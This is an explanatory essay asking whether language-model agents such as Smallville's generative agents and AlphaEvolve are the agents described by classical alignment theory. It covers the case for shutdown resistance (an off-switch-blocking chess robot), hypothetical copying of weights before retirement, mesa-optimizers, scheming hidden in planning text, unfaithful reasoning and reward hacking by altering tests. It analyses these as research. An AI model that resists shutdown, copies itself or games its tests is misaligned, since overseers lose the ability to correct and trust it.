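# Whether language-model agents are the agents that classical alignment theory described

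## The agent of the classical theory and the parts of a deployed system

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Much of its early theory, from roughly 2007 to 2019, concerned the classical agent, a machine that nobody had built. This agent is a single system with one stable goal, and it picks each action for its expected effect on that goal. Theorists mostly reasoned about it without assuming how it would be built. They concluded that it would tend to resist shutdown, gather resources and protect its goal from change, largely regardless of what the goal was.

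The AI agents that firms run in 2026 have many parts and more than one maker. The central part is a large language model, a neural network that produces text, which its developer trained in several stages. The operator, meaning the person or firm that sets the agent up and can instruct or stop it, wrote standing instructions for it. A computer program called the scaffold runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. People look at the output, ask again and keep what they like. Together, these parts and people make up a composite system. Whether the conclusions of classical alignment theory hold for composite systems depends partly on how the machines behave and partly on what those conclusions were about.

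### Three versions of the classical agent

Writers have described the classical agent by the pattern of its choices, by the procedure that produces them, and by what may happen inside a trained network. People often conflate these descriptions, although a system can fit one without fitting another.

The description by choices comes from economics. Suppose that an agent can take any of several actions *a*, that each action may lead to various outcomes *o*, and that a utility function *U* gives every outcome a number for its desirability. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

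$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) based his predictions in *The Basic AI Drives* on this picture. The transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, states the underlying theorem in words. It says that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, for some utility function *U* and some set of probabilities *P*, or else others can exploit it (the "money pump" argument, whose force is disputed). The theorem requires only that some *U* and *P* fit the agent's observed choices, so the agent need not contain a list of utilities or do any sums.

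Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess, and a few invented figures show how the formula produces the result he feared. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins from now on, and its owner reaches for the off switch. If the robot allows this, it wins no more games, so the expected utility is 0. If it tries to block the switch, with an even chance of success and 60 more wins if it succeeds, the expected utility is 0.5 × 60 = 30. A robot that maximizes expected utility therefore tries to block the switch. The owner's wishes don't affect the result because *U* doesn't include them. If *U* had counted only the games in one match that was already over, both actions would have had the same expected utility, and the formula would not have predicted that the robot would resist.

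One difficulty with this version is that an observer can easily find a utility function that fits a system's behaviour by choosing it after seeing the behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. A cap "maximises" the function that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else, which tells us nothing about caps. Describing a system by its choices is therefore informative only if someone specifies the goal beforehand, in terms of outcomes the system could have failed to bring about.

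In a more demanding version, the agent is a planner. It generates possible courses of action, uses a model of the world to predict the result of each, and takes the one whose predicted result scores best. Strong chess programs of the 2010s worked this way. Human programmers wrote the search through possible moves, and a neural network supplied learned estimates of which positions were promising. Tic-tac-toe shows how a planner differs from the first version. A short list of rules can play the game perfectly, so its moves fit the same utility function as a planner's, but it doesn't predict or compare results. If the rules of the game change, a planner that knows the new rules will adapt, while the list will keep producing the old moves. Telling the two apart therefore requires changing the situation or reading the program.

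In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) had something like the planner in mind, since he used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. He gave the theory's predictions their standard form in two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine might care only about the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because these aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Such aims are called instrumental goals because the agent values them as means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting final goals from change, improving reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources.

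Each of these has conditions that later discussion tends to omit. The argument for self-preservation applies only to an agent that has a final goal about the future and whose continued existence would help achieve it. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways of getting or using them, or that faces rivals of similar power. An agent must also recognise an instrumental reason before it can act on it, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons. He says the thesis predicts an agent's aims but not its particular acts, since a clever agent might pursue those aims in ways that no observer thought of. A single episode in which an agent leaves some resource alone is therefore weak evidence for or against the thesis.

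Omohundro made a bolder claim, that the same pressures act on a system whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and held that they are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His argument relies on self-improvement. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find that its inconsistencies work against its goals, remove them, and write its goals down clearly so that its later versions would keep to them. The utility function is thus a result of self-improvement. This step of the argument doesn't apply to a system that cannot rewrite itself, although its designers, or competition between products, might push it the same way.

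In the remaining version, nobody designs the agent. In machine learning, programmers specify an objective, such as the number of correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the outputs score well. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if the trained network ran a search of its own. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that fits this definition is a learned optimizer, which they named a "mesa-optimizer". The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it.

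The trouble they foresaw comes from the fact that training judges the network by its behaviour. On the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy for its own goal, they write the relation in two lines:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big], \qquad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

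Here θ stands for the weights, π for a policy (a rule that takes situations to actions), *O*<sub>base</sub> for the objective that the programmers chose, and *O*<sub>mesa</sub> for the goal that the network uses in its own search. The left-hand expression, which describes training, contains *O*<sub>mesa</sub> only through the behaviour it produces. Any internal goal that leads to high scores in the training situations will therefore pass. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. If the system is then placed among blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate just as skilfully to the furniture. This version of the theory thus adds the prediction that the learned goal can differ from the training goal, and that the difference may stay hidden until conditions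 change.

Why should training produce a searcher at all, when it could produce a large stock of good habits? The paper has a toy model for this. Measure search effort in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidates. Let training have *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* situations that each need a different policy. Building a network able to do *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*), and what remains of the budget is spread over all *N* situations. Each situation then receives

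$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. If *f* is smooth and climbs ever more steeply, and the budget suffices, the best *x* lies where *f*′(*x*) = *N*. In words, one more bit of internal search is worth buying as long as it costs fewer than *N* bits of training, because the network can use that bit afresh in every situation. Greater variety in the environment favours a searcher. The authors call the model a sketch with many questionable assumptions.

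Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network is more likely to develop a learned optimizer if it can save and recall information, because this gives it more time to compute. They also argued that search built by programmers outside the network reduces the need for search within it. A scaffold can supply both memory and external search, so its net effect on what the network learns is hard to predict. They thought that the systems of the time produced no dangerous learned optimizers, but that checking any given network would be difficult without a precise definition of a learned optimizer and tools for reading networks. They left open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

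### One coding request, part by part

Suppose a developer at a small firm asks a coding agent to find out why customers in one time zone see yesterday's date on their invoices, and to fix the problem.

The base model is the oldest layer of the system that answers her. It is a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. On its own it would continue her message, likely with another complaint or a forum reply asking which version of the software she uses. The base model contributes knowledge of programming languages, time zones and how people repair such faults. No one wrote rules for any of this. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that it comes from fairly generic learning algorithms and exposure to a great deal of data. Learning to predict text does not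 by itself give the model a preference for a repaired invoice over a fluent discussion of one. However, Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that a network that models people well might reuse the same machinery to pursue goals, because people often pursue goals.

Post-training turns the base model into one that treats her message as a job. Developers train it further with examples of good answers, ratings, and reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a reward. Part of this work gives the model its persona, the character it presents to users. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, the leading methods for shaping a model's conduct usually compare two text outputs for one short input, which is quite different from working through a long session with real files. Skill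 at such sessions comes more from another kind of training. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. The method suits code, because tests fail quickly and visibly, but not legal advice, which only a qualified practitioner can judge. In the notation above, the reward is part of *O*<sub>base</sub>. Rewarding the model for passing tests does not establish that the finished model has a goal of passing tests, or any other goal.

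The scaffold puts the operator's text, called the system prompt, before the developer's request. It might tell the agent to work only in one code repository, run all tests before finishing and leave the billing records alone. The system prompt and the request may be the only places where anyone has written down, in plain words, what this run is for. The operator can change the system prompt in a minute, without changing the model's weights.

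The scaffold then assembles the input, including a list of the tools and the format that commands must have. The model produces some text about likely causes and a command to search the code for date functions. The scaffold recognises the command, executes it, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. In its next outputs, the model gives commands to open a file, edit it and run the tests, one at a time. Two tests fail, the scaffold adds the error messages to the next input, and the cycle continues until the model produces a closing message or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps. Reid and colleagues describe this cycle as planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system without it as an AI agent. They call the program that runs the loop a "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the added tools and memory, though in its wider sense "scaffold" covers both.

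The model's text takes effect through the tools. A text editor changes the program, and a command line can change nearly anything on the machine. The test suite is a tool that is also used to judge each attempt.

Descriptions of such systems tend to attribute the thinking to the model. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes models as "central planners", and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the model the agent's "cognitive engine". This is often accurate, but a scaffold can also select among the model's outputs. For example, it can start five instances, each a separate run of the same weights with its own context, have each write a repair, and keep the one that passes the most tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report a result of Yao and colleagues on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines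 four numbers to make 24. A simple scaffold raised the success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%. It had the model propose several partial solutions and rate them, then continued from the best. The model produced the proposals and ratings, but a procedure written by the researchers determined when to branch and which branches to keep, and someone who saw only the finished answers could easily have credited the model with that part too.

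The last part is the developer. Depending on its settings, the scaffold may stop for her approval before risky steps, and these checkpoints determine how much the agent does by itself. She reads the first repair and rejects it because it changes dates already stored in the database, then asks again and accepts the second, so part of her role is again selection. She also has the wider goal that customers should receive correct invoices, which the written request only outlines.

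### Matching a claim to a system

The conclusions of the classical theory have the form "an agent with property X will do Y". Observing whether a system does Y tests such a claim only if the system, or an identifiable part of it, has X.

Suppose that while working on the invoices, the agent opens an email saying that the operator will retire the model tomorrow. The agent fixes the date function, reports that it has finished, and the run ends. Bostrom's claim about self-preservation applies to agents with a final goal that concerns the future, so this result isn't evidence against it if the only goal involved was to fix one function tonight. Now suppose the agent instead copies the model's weights to another machine. This behaviour matches the prediction, and it supports the claim if something in the system chose the copying because of what a surviving copy could later achieve. But the same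 commands might have resulted from a line in the system prompt about backing everything up before an upgrade, or from stories in the training text in which a machine that is about to be replaced saves itself.

What an experiment shows also depends on which part of the system it examined. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use a similar case of retirement to compare two kinds of input. In a questionnaire, the model reads a few sentences describing the dilemma and is asked whether it would copy itself. A deployed agent receives a stream of material in which one email mentions the new version, among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office chat, and no one poses the question. The questionnaire shows what the model writes about a dilemma that somebody has already picked out for it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite tests in which models refused harmful requests in conversation, while agents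 built on the same models often carried them out. They also cite a study in which standard post-training corrected a misbehaving model's conduct in chat but not in tasks with tools. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is enough to show that we cannot simply infer a property of the whole system from the model alone, and inferring a property of the model from the system looks no safer.

Agency can also be a matter of degree. Chai and Railton break it into seven capacities: representation of the environment, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system has each capacity to some degree, and a robot vacuum cleaner and a person differ in how much they have of each. Chai and Railton add that a group of agents can itself be capable of agency. Researchers have since proposed several formal measures of goal-directedness, which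 generally means the degree to which the pursuit of a stated goal explains behaviour. A composite system might score high on goal-directedness when none of its components does, or a component might score high when the whole system does not.

Four questions help to find where, if anywhere, a given system has the properties that a classical claim requires:

1. Where did the goal come from?
2. Which part did the searching or selecting?
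3. What persisted over time?
4. What would change if someone replaced one part?

In the invoice case, the goal came from the developer's message, the system prompt set limits on it, and post-training had made the model likely to act on both. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports that some critics think systems built on language models only imitate agency, because they have no goal-directedness apart from their prompts. Chai and Railton agree that people outside the system mostly set its goals for now. But the classical arguments never required an agent to invent its own goal, and Omohundro's robot also got its goal of playing chess from its builders. The arguments required that the goal stay fixed once it was there and govern the agent's choices as circumstances changed. A goal that disappears when the operator deletes a sentence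 doesn't meet that requirement, at least as a property of the model, though it might still be a stable goal of the firm that keeps restoring the sentence.

In the same episode, the search and selection could have happened inside the network, in the reasoning text it produced, in a scaffold that compared repairs, or in the developer's own work. Claims about learned optimizers concern only what happens inside the network. Success at a hard task shows that enough search took place somewhere, during training or afterwards, but it is weak evidence of where.

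A model keeps only its weights from one session to the next, and the session does not change them. The context disappears when the run ends, leaving the changed code, any notes the scaffold saved for later runs, and the developer's intentions. Bostrom had already observed that software can copy itself and swap memories, so for some purposes it might be better to tell agents apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by bodies or memories. On that view, a goal in a text file that successive instances read and act on could be a better candidate for the classical agent than any of the instances. Ending one instance would then not threaten that agent, and the absence of resistance to shutdown would be unsurprising.

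Of the four methods, replacement is the closest to an experiment. If a different model in the same scaffold, with the same prompt, behaves in the same way, the explanation probably lies in what stayed constant. The Game of 24 comparison replaced the scaffold instead of the model. Such swaps are common in practice, because a model sold to other firms can end up in many scaffolds that its maker neither wrote nor controls. Replacement can mislead, though, when a behaviour depends on two parts together. A reckless instruction may do harm only with a model that follows it, and the model may do no harm without the instruction. Removing either one stops the behaviour, so a single swap would wrongly suggest that the part removed was the whole cause.

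## The 2023 generative agents, whose goals were written in text

Some composite systems keep their goal in a file that anyone can open and read. The best-known early example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. Each of its 25 characters was run by a program that repeatedly called the language model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers wanted believable behaviour that would be useful in games or for rehearsing a difficult conversation. They say that phrases such as "the agent goes to the shop" are shorthand and do not imply genuine agency. Two philosophers nevertheless argued that this design gave reason to expect advanced AI to be easier to control, and their argument depends on how the text in the files led to behaviour.

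### From a paragraph to a party

Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory. It then added observations in the same form, for example that the refrigerator is empty. Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream. Each entry contains text and the times it was created and last accessed.

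The list soon became too long for the model to take in at once, so the program had to choose which memories to show it. It gave every memory a score for the current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\,\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\,\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}$$

The researchers set all three weights α to 1 and rescaled each quantity to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six days. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the program stores the memory. Tidying a room gets 2, and asking a crush out gets 8. For relevance, the model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program measures how closely the memory's list matches the one for the current situation. The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt.

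Suppose that Maria Lopez walks into the café where Isabella Rodriguez works, and that Isabella's stream holds only three memories. With invented figures, the scores come out like this:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance rating | Similarity to situation | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 24 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.59 + 0.17 + 0.67 = 1.43 |
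| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

The party ranks first even though the program has not retrieved it for a day, and retrieving it now restores its recency. A goal that seldom scores well loses recency, which makes the program even less likely to retrieve it. The goal always stays in the file, but it affects an action only if it reaches the prompt, either directly or through a plan or summary that the model made from it. Park and colleagues found that failure to retrieve the relevant memory was among the most common errors.

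Another process, reflection, adds general conclusions to the stream. It runs when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The program gives the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for three broad questions that those records could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for conclusions that cite the supporting records. Without this process, when the character Klaus Mueller was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. With it, the stream also recorded that Klaus and Maria both cared about research, and he named Maria.

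To plan a character's day, the program gives the model a summary of the character and the character's observations, and the model writes a plan. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) describes this plan as going from coarse to fine. The plan is also added to the memory stream and shapes later steps until events lead the model to revise it. At each step the model writes a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", and the game engine translates this into movement.

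The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold the party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. She invited friends and customers as she met them, spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating, and asked Maria to help. Maria, whose description mentioned a crush on Klaus, invited him. Five characters came. Park and colleagues supplied only Isabella's intention and Maria's crush, whereas the developer of a conventional game would have had to script each character's part.

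The characters also adapted when users intervened. When a user changed the status of Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made breakfast again, which a fixed list of moves would not have produced. Users could also give a character a new goal by adding one sentence as the character's "inner voice", without changing anything else in the system. When John's inner voice told him that he would run against Sam in the local election, he announced his candidacy to his wife and son.

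### The argument that readable goals are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, call systems of this kind language agents. Such a system repeatedly calls a language model to pursue goals that people can read. The model does the reasoning, and the surrounding program determines how each stored sentence is used in it. A sentence works as a belief when the program supplies it as information, or as a desire when the program asks for a plan to satisfy it. Their argument requires only that the system behaves as if it believes and wants things, not that it really does.

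Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin their argument with reward misspecification, in which programmers reward something other than what they meant. They cite an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English, so nobody would have to express the task as a formula, and its model has enough common sense to distinguish flipping the brick from stacking it.

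The next problem is goal misgeneralisation, which the red doors in the previous section illustrated. The philosophers' example is a system trained with rewards for opening chests with keys, where there were many chests and few keys. When the proportions changed, it went on collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent with the goal "open the chests" written in its file should stop collecting keys once it has enough, provided it knows what they are for. If a colour and a shape always occur together, the agent's owner can tell it which one matters.

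The last of the three problems is opacity, since no one can read a plan off the weights of a neural network. The generative agents, however, keep their plans in a memory file that anyone can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network producing the plans remains obscure, but they compare it to a human brain, since we can understand a person's reasons without understanding their neurons. They add that an overseer, even a weaker AI system, could check the written plans and stop the dangerous ones.

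These three steps lead to an estimate. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had broken down the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with catastrophic results, into a chain of conditional probabilities. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the last four, which concern what happens once AGI exists: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this disempowers humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10%. If language agents cut the first and third figures tenfold and halve the second, it becomes

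$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

or 0.05%. With gentler reductions, of a half for the first and third figures and a quarter for the second, they get 1.9%.

The lower figure is fragile because all three reductions assume that the text governs what the system does. If there is a one-in-five chance that this assumption is false, and the risk in that case stays at 10%, the overall risk is at least 0.2 × 10% = 2%, forty times the lower figure. The estimate also assumes that developers will choose language agents, which the authors expected because such agents are capable, easy to instruct and easy to understand.

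In Smallville, the inner-voice case supports the assumption that text governs behaviour. But the characters also spoke too formally, though none of their descriptions specified this, and Park and colleagues attribute it to the model's training to follow instructions. The fault is harmless, but it shows that post-training affected all the characters regardless of their descriptions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves report that training on human ratings can make models flatter their users. Writing the party goal in English removes the need for a reward function for the party, but the model keeps whatever it learned from earlier reward functions.

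### What critics replied

In online discussion of the paper, one critic imagined a program that reverses every task before storing it and reverses it again on reading, so that the file would contain the opposite of what the agent was about to do. The authors replied that they had never claimed that stored sentences must carry their ordinary meaning. Someone who knows the program can still translate the file correctly. This is a good answer for the scaffold, which is ordinary code, but it is less convincing for the model, because part of the translation from sentence to action happens in the weights, where nobody can look it up.

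Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a more serious worry, that a future model might have aims of its own and, when asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, write a plan that also served those aims. They think the model would find this very difficult. The prompts don't reveal that the model's answers drive an agent, so the model has no reason to slant them. The weights do not change while the agent runs, so any long scheme would have to be in the memory file, where people could find it. In the discussion, they write that the model would need to work out from isolated prompts that an agent was using it, form a plan to manipulate that agent, and store the plan where only later calls to the model would recognise it.

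Critics thought a capable model could easily infer that it was running in a loop if its prompt listed several approaches already tried and why each had failed. They also doubted that the model would need to store a scheme in its memory file. If similar prompts led it to the same scheme every time, it could work the scheme out again at each call. These arguments are not evidence that any model has behaved this way, but they do show that a memory file with no trace of a scheme doesn't prove that the model has none.

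The written reasoning also may not be the reasoning that produced the action. The paper discusses experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a hint in the prompt swayed two models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a language agent's prompts would contain no such hints, and that they failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4, a newer model. The first answer is hard to accept for Smallville, where prompts included memories of what other characters had said. For example, Tom's remark to Isabella that Sam Moore was out of touch might sway an answer.

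Another objection became more prominent by 2025, as models began to reason at length. It doesn't assume that the agent has a hidden aim. An agent doing a long task has to keep checking the purpose of each step, or it will waste effort on steps that no longer help. The same habit can lead it to examine the purpose of the whole task, and then why it follows the user's instructions at all. It might conclude that it should keep following them, but it might also reinterpret "be helpful" or "avoid harm" in a way its makers never considered. If it has a lasting memory, the new interpretation could carry over into later work. Those who raise this possibility admit that they can't predict the outcome, and by late 2025 they knew of no experiment that had tested it directly.

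The paper comes closest to an answer in a thought experiment about a mining submarine. A language agent, out of contact with its owners, discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the agent might keep mining, though they think a human might do the same, and they expect the agent's reasons to remain readable. Readable reasons would help someone monitoring the agent, but they would not keep its goal fixed.

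Who writes the text also matters. Yum argued in 2024 that making systems easier to align could reduce safety overall, because malicious people can use obedient systems to do harm. Kirk-Giannini shares many of these concerns, but replies that the original claim was only about people losing control of a system.

### Training the model inside its scaffold

The objection that has gained the most force since 2023 concerns training. Critics predicted that developers would train the model to do well in the agent loop, rather than just put a loop around a general reasoner, because the resulting agent would work better. The authors answered that such a system was "quite different from a language agent", and that they were claiming only that a safe way of building agents existed. This answer protects the claim about design but weakens the probability estimate, which depended on developers choosing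 that design. The paper had warned that if language agents performed worse than systems trained by reinforcement learning, money would flow to the reinforcement learning systems.

Developers have since combined the two. The automatically checked rewards that Reid and colleagues describe can cover a whole episode with tools, from the written task to the last command. Training can also include reflection. A training program can have the model write lessons to a memory file and also reward an attempt for completing more subtasks than earlier ones, which changes the weights.

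A little notation shows which premise suffers. At each step *t* the system acts according to

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(g, m_t, o_t)$$

where *g* is the written goal, *m<sub>t</sub>* the retrieved memories, *o<sub>t</sub>* the latest observation and θ the model's weights. In Smallville, developers had fixed θ before anyone wrote a word about Isabella. Training inside the loop instead adjusts θ to raise the expected reward *R* over whole episodes, so *R* plays the part of *O*<sub>base</sub> in Hubinger and colleagues' formula.

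The reward is again a formula written by programmers, and it may reward the wrong thing. If *R* is 1 when all tests pass, the coding agent from the previous section gets the full reward for repairing the date function, but also for altering the tests, unless the developers prevent it. If altering the tests is often rewarded, the weights may acquire a tendency to do so. The file doesn't mention this tendency, and the next user's instructions may not remove it.

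The premise that the model is a neutral reasoner with no training in acting through a scaffold has therefore weakened. So has the argument that a model would not know it was part of an agent, since a model trained on thousands of episodes with tools has had ample opportunity to learn what such episodes look like. But instructions and saved notes are still in readable text, and an operator can still change a task by rewriting a sentence. Training in the loop could even strengthen the text's control, because a model that must handle thousands of differently worded tasks earns more reward if it reads each one carefully. Whether training strengthens or weakens that control depends on how well the rewards match the instructions.

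### Where the goal was in Smallville

The researchers wrote Isabella's goal, and John's candidacy came from a user. The model supplied the knowledge that a party needs guests and decorations. Like the invoice repair, the party was a short task with a fixed end, so the fact that no agent tried to gather resources or avoid shutdown is not evidence against Bostrom's argument.

The scaffold and the model each did part of the search. The scaffold searched the memory stream and selected what the model would see, and the model wrote the plans. The scaffold scored memories, but unlike the planner in classical theory, it did not generate rival plans and compare their predicted results. If the system made any such comparison, it did so inside the network, and the experiment did not measure what happened there.

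Each call to the model left nothing behind except the text that the program saved in the memory stream, so a character was closer to a file than to any run of the model. Her goal lasted as long as the file did, but it affected her behavior only when it was in the prompt.

Changing a sentence replaced a character's goal. Park and colleagues also interviewed the characters with different restrictions on their access to memory, reflection and planning, and found that all three contributed to how believable the characters were. The interviews did not measure how steadily the characters pursued a goal. The most informative change today would be to swap the model, running the same 25 descriptions on one trained only for conversation and on one trained by reinforcement learning in tool loops. If the second model gave pharmacists, students and café owners the same tendency, and their descriptions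 did not mention it, that tendency would come from the weights.

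## AlphaEvolve, a search program built around a language model

The Smallville scaffold chose which memories the model would see, but it never compared one plan with another. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is built around such comparisons. It uses language models to write code, scores each result automatically, and builds on the results that score well. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as an evolutionary coding agent. Its goal is a scoring program, so a user can change it precisely and see which parts of the system respond.

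### How the loop works

The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluator. The evaluator is a function *h* that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. The scaffold then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, and a few other programs as inspiration.
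2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits to the parent.
4. The scaffold applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting child program.
5. The child enters the database with its score and may later become a parent.

Novikov and colleagues give an example in which the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model replies that the network is too small and may overfit, and it edits the code to add layers and change the training method. The evaluator then trains the new classifier to test whether the changes helped.

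The database keeps the highest-scoring programs along with others that differ from them, because a search that always extended its best program could get stuck refining one mediocre idea. This approach borrows from two older techniques, one that keeps the best example of each kind and one that lets separate populations develop side by side.

In symbols, let *D<sub>t</sub>* be the database at step *t*, *M*<sub>θ</sub> the model with weights θ, and *c<sub>t</sub>* the child program:

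$$c_t \sim M_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid \text{prompt}(D_t)\big), \qquad D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{(c_t,\ h(c_t))\}$$

The evaluator *h* appears only in the second expression. Unless the user also describes the goal in the prompt, the evaluator can influence the model only through the database, by determining which programs appear in the prompt and their scores. The weights θ have no subscript *t* because they stay fixed throughout.

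AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch (2023), also from Google DeepMind. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, used small models, and needed millions of samples from them. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. It used two larger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

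AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used it this way in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a mathematical object. The evaluator scores each program by the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore produce a program that searches millions of candidates with little compute.

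### What it found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical method and, after 15 successive changes to the code, produced a search program that found the 48-multiplication procedure. The procedure works for complex numbers and, like Strassen's, can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

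Another problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%.

The third result is a short formula that ranks machines for each incoming job in Google's data centres. The data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory while its processor is still partly free, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula using a simulator as the evaluator. After testing the formula on data that the search had not used, Google installed it across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred this method to deep reinforcement learning partly because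 engineers can read and debug a formula.

*We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced in July 2026 that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve.

### Testing for an agent by changing the evaluator

AlphaEvolve clearly optimizes something, but it is less clear which part of it is the optimizer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal test for such questions. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

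The test separates a variable's value from its mechanism, the rule that produces the value. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

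and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now move the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. Its rule for choosing has responded to a change in how positions lead to cheese. As a further check, suppose the ice carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose. Moving the cheese would then give it no reason to change its rule. A variable that passes both checks counts as a decision, and the variable it responds to for its own sake counts as a utility.

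We can apply the same test to AlphaEvolve. Suppose a user who has been scoring programs by speed replaces *h* with a function that scores them by how little memory they use. The loop will end with a different program. If the evaluator assigned scores at random, regardless of what the programs did, making high scores more or less common would not steer the result. The final program therefore counts as a decision, the score as a utility, and the whole loop as an agent in this sense.

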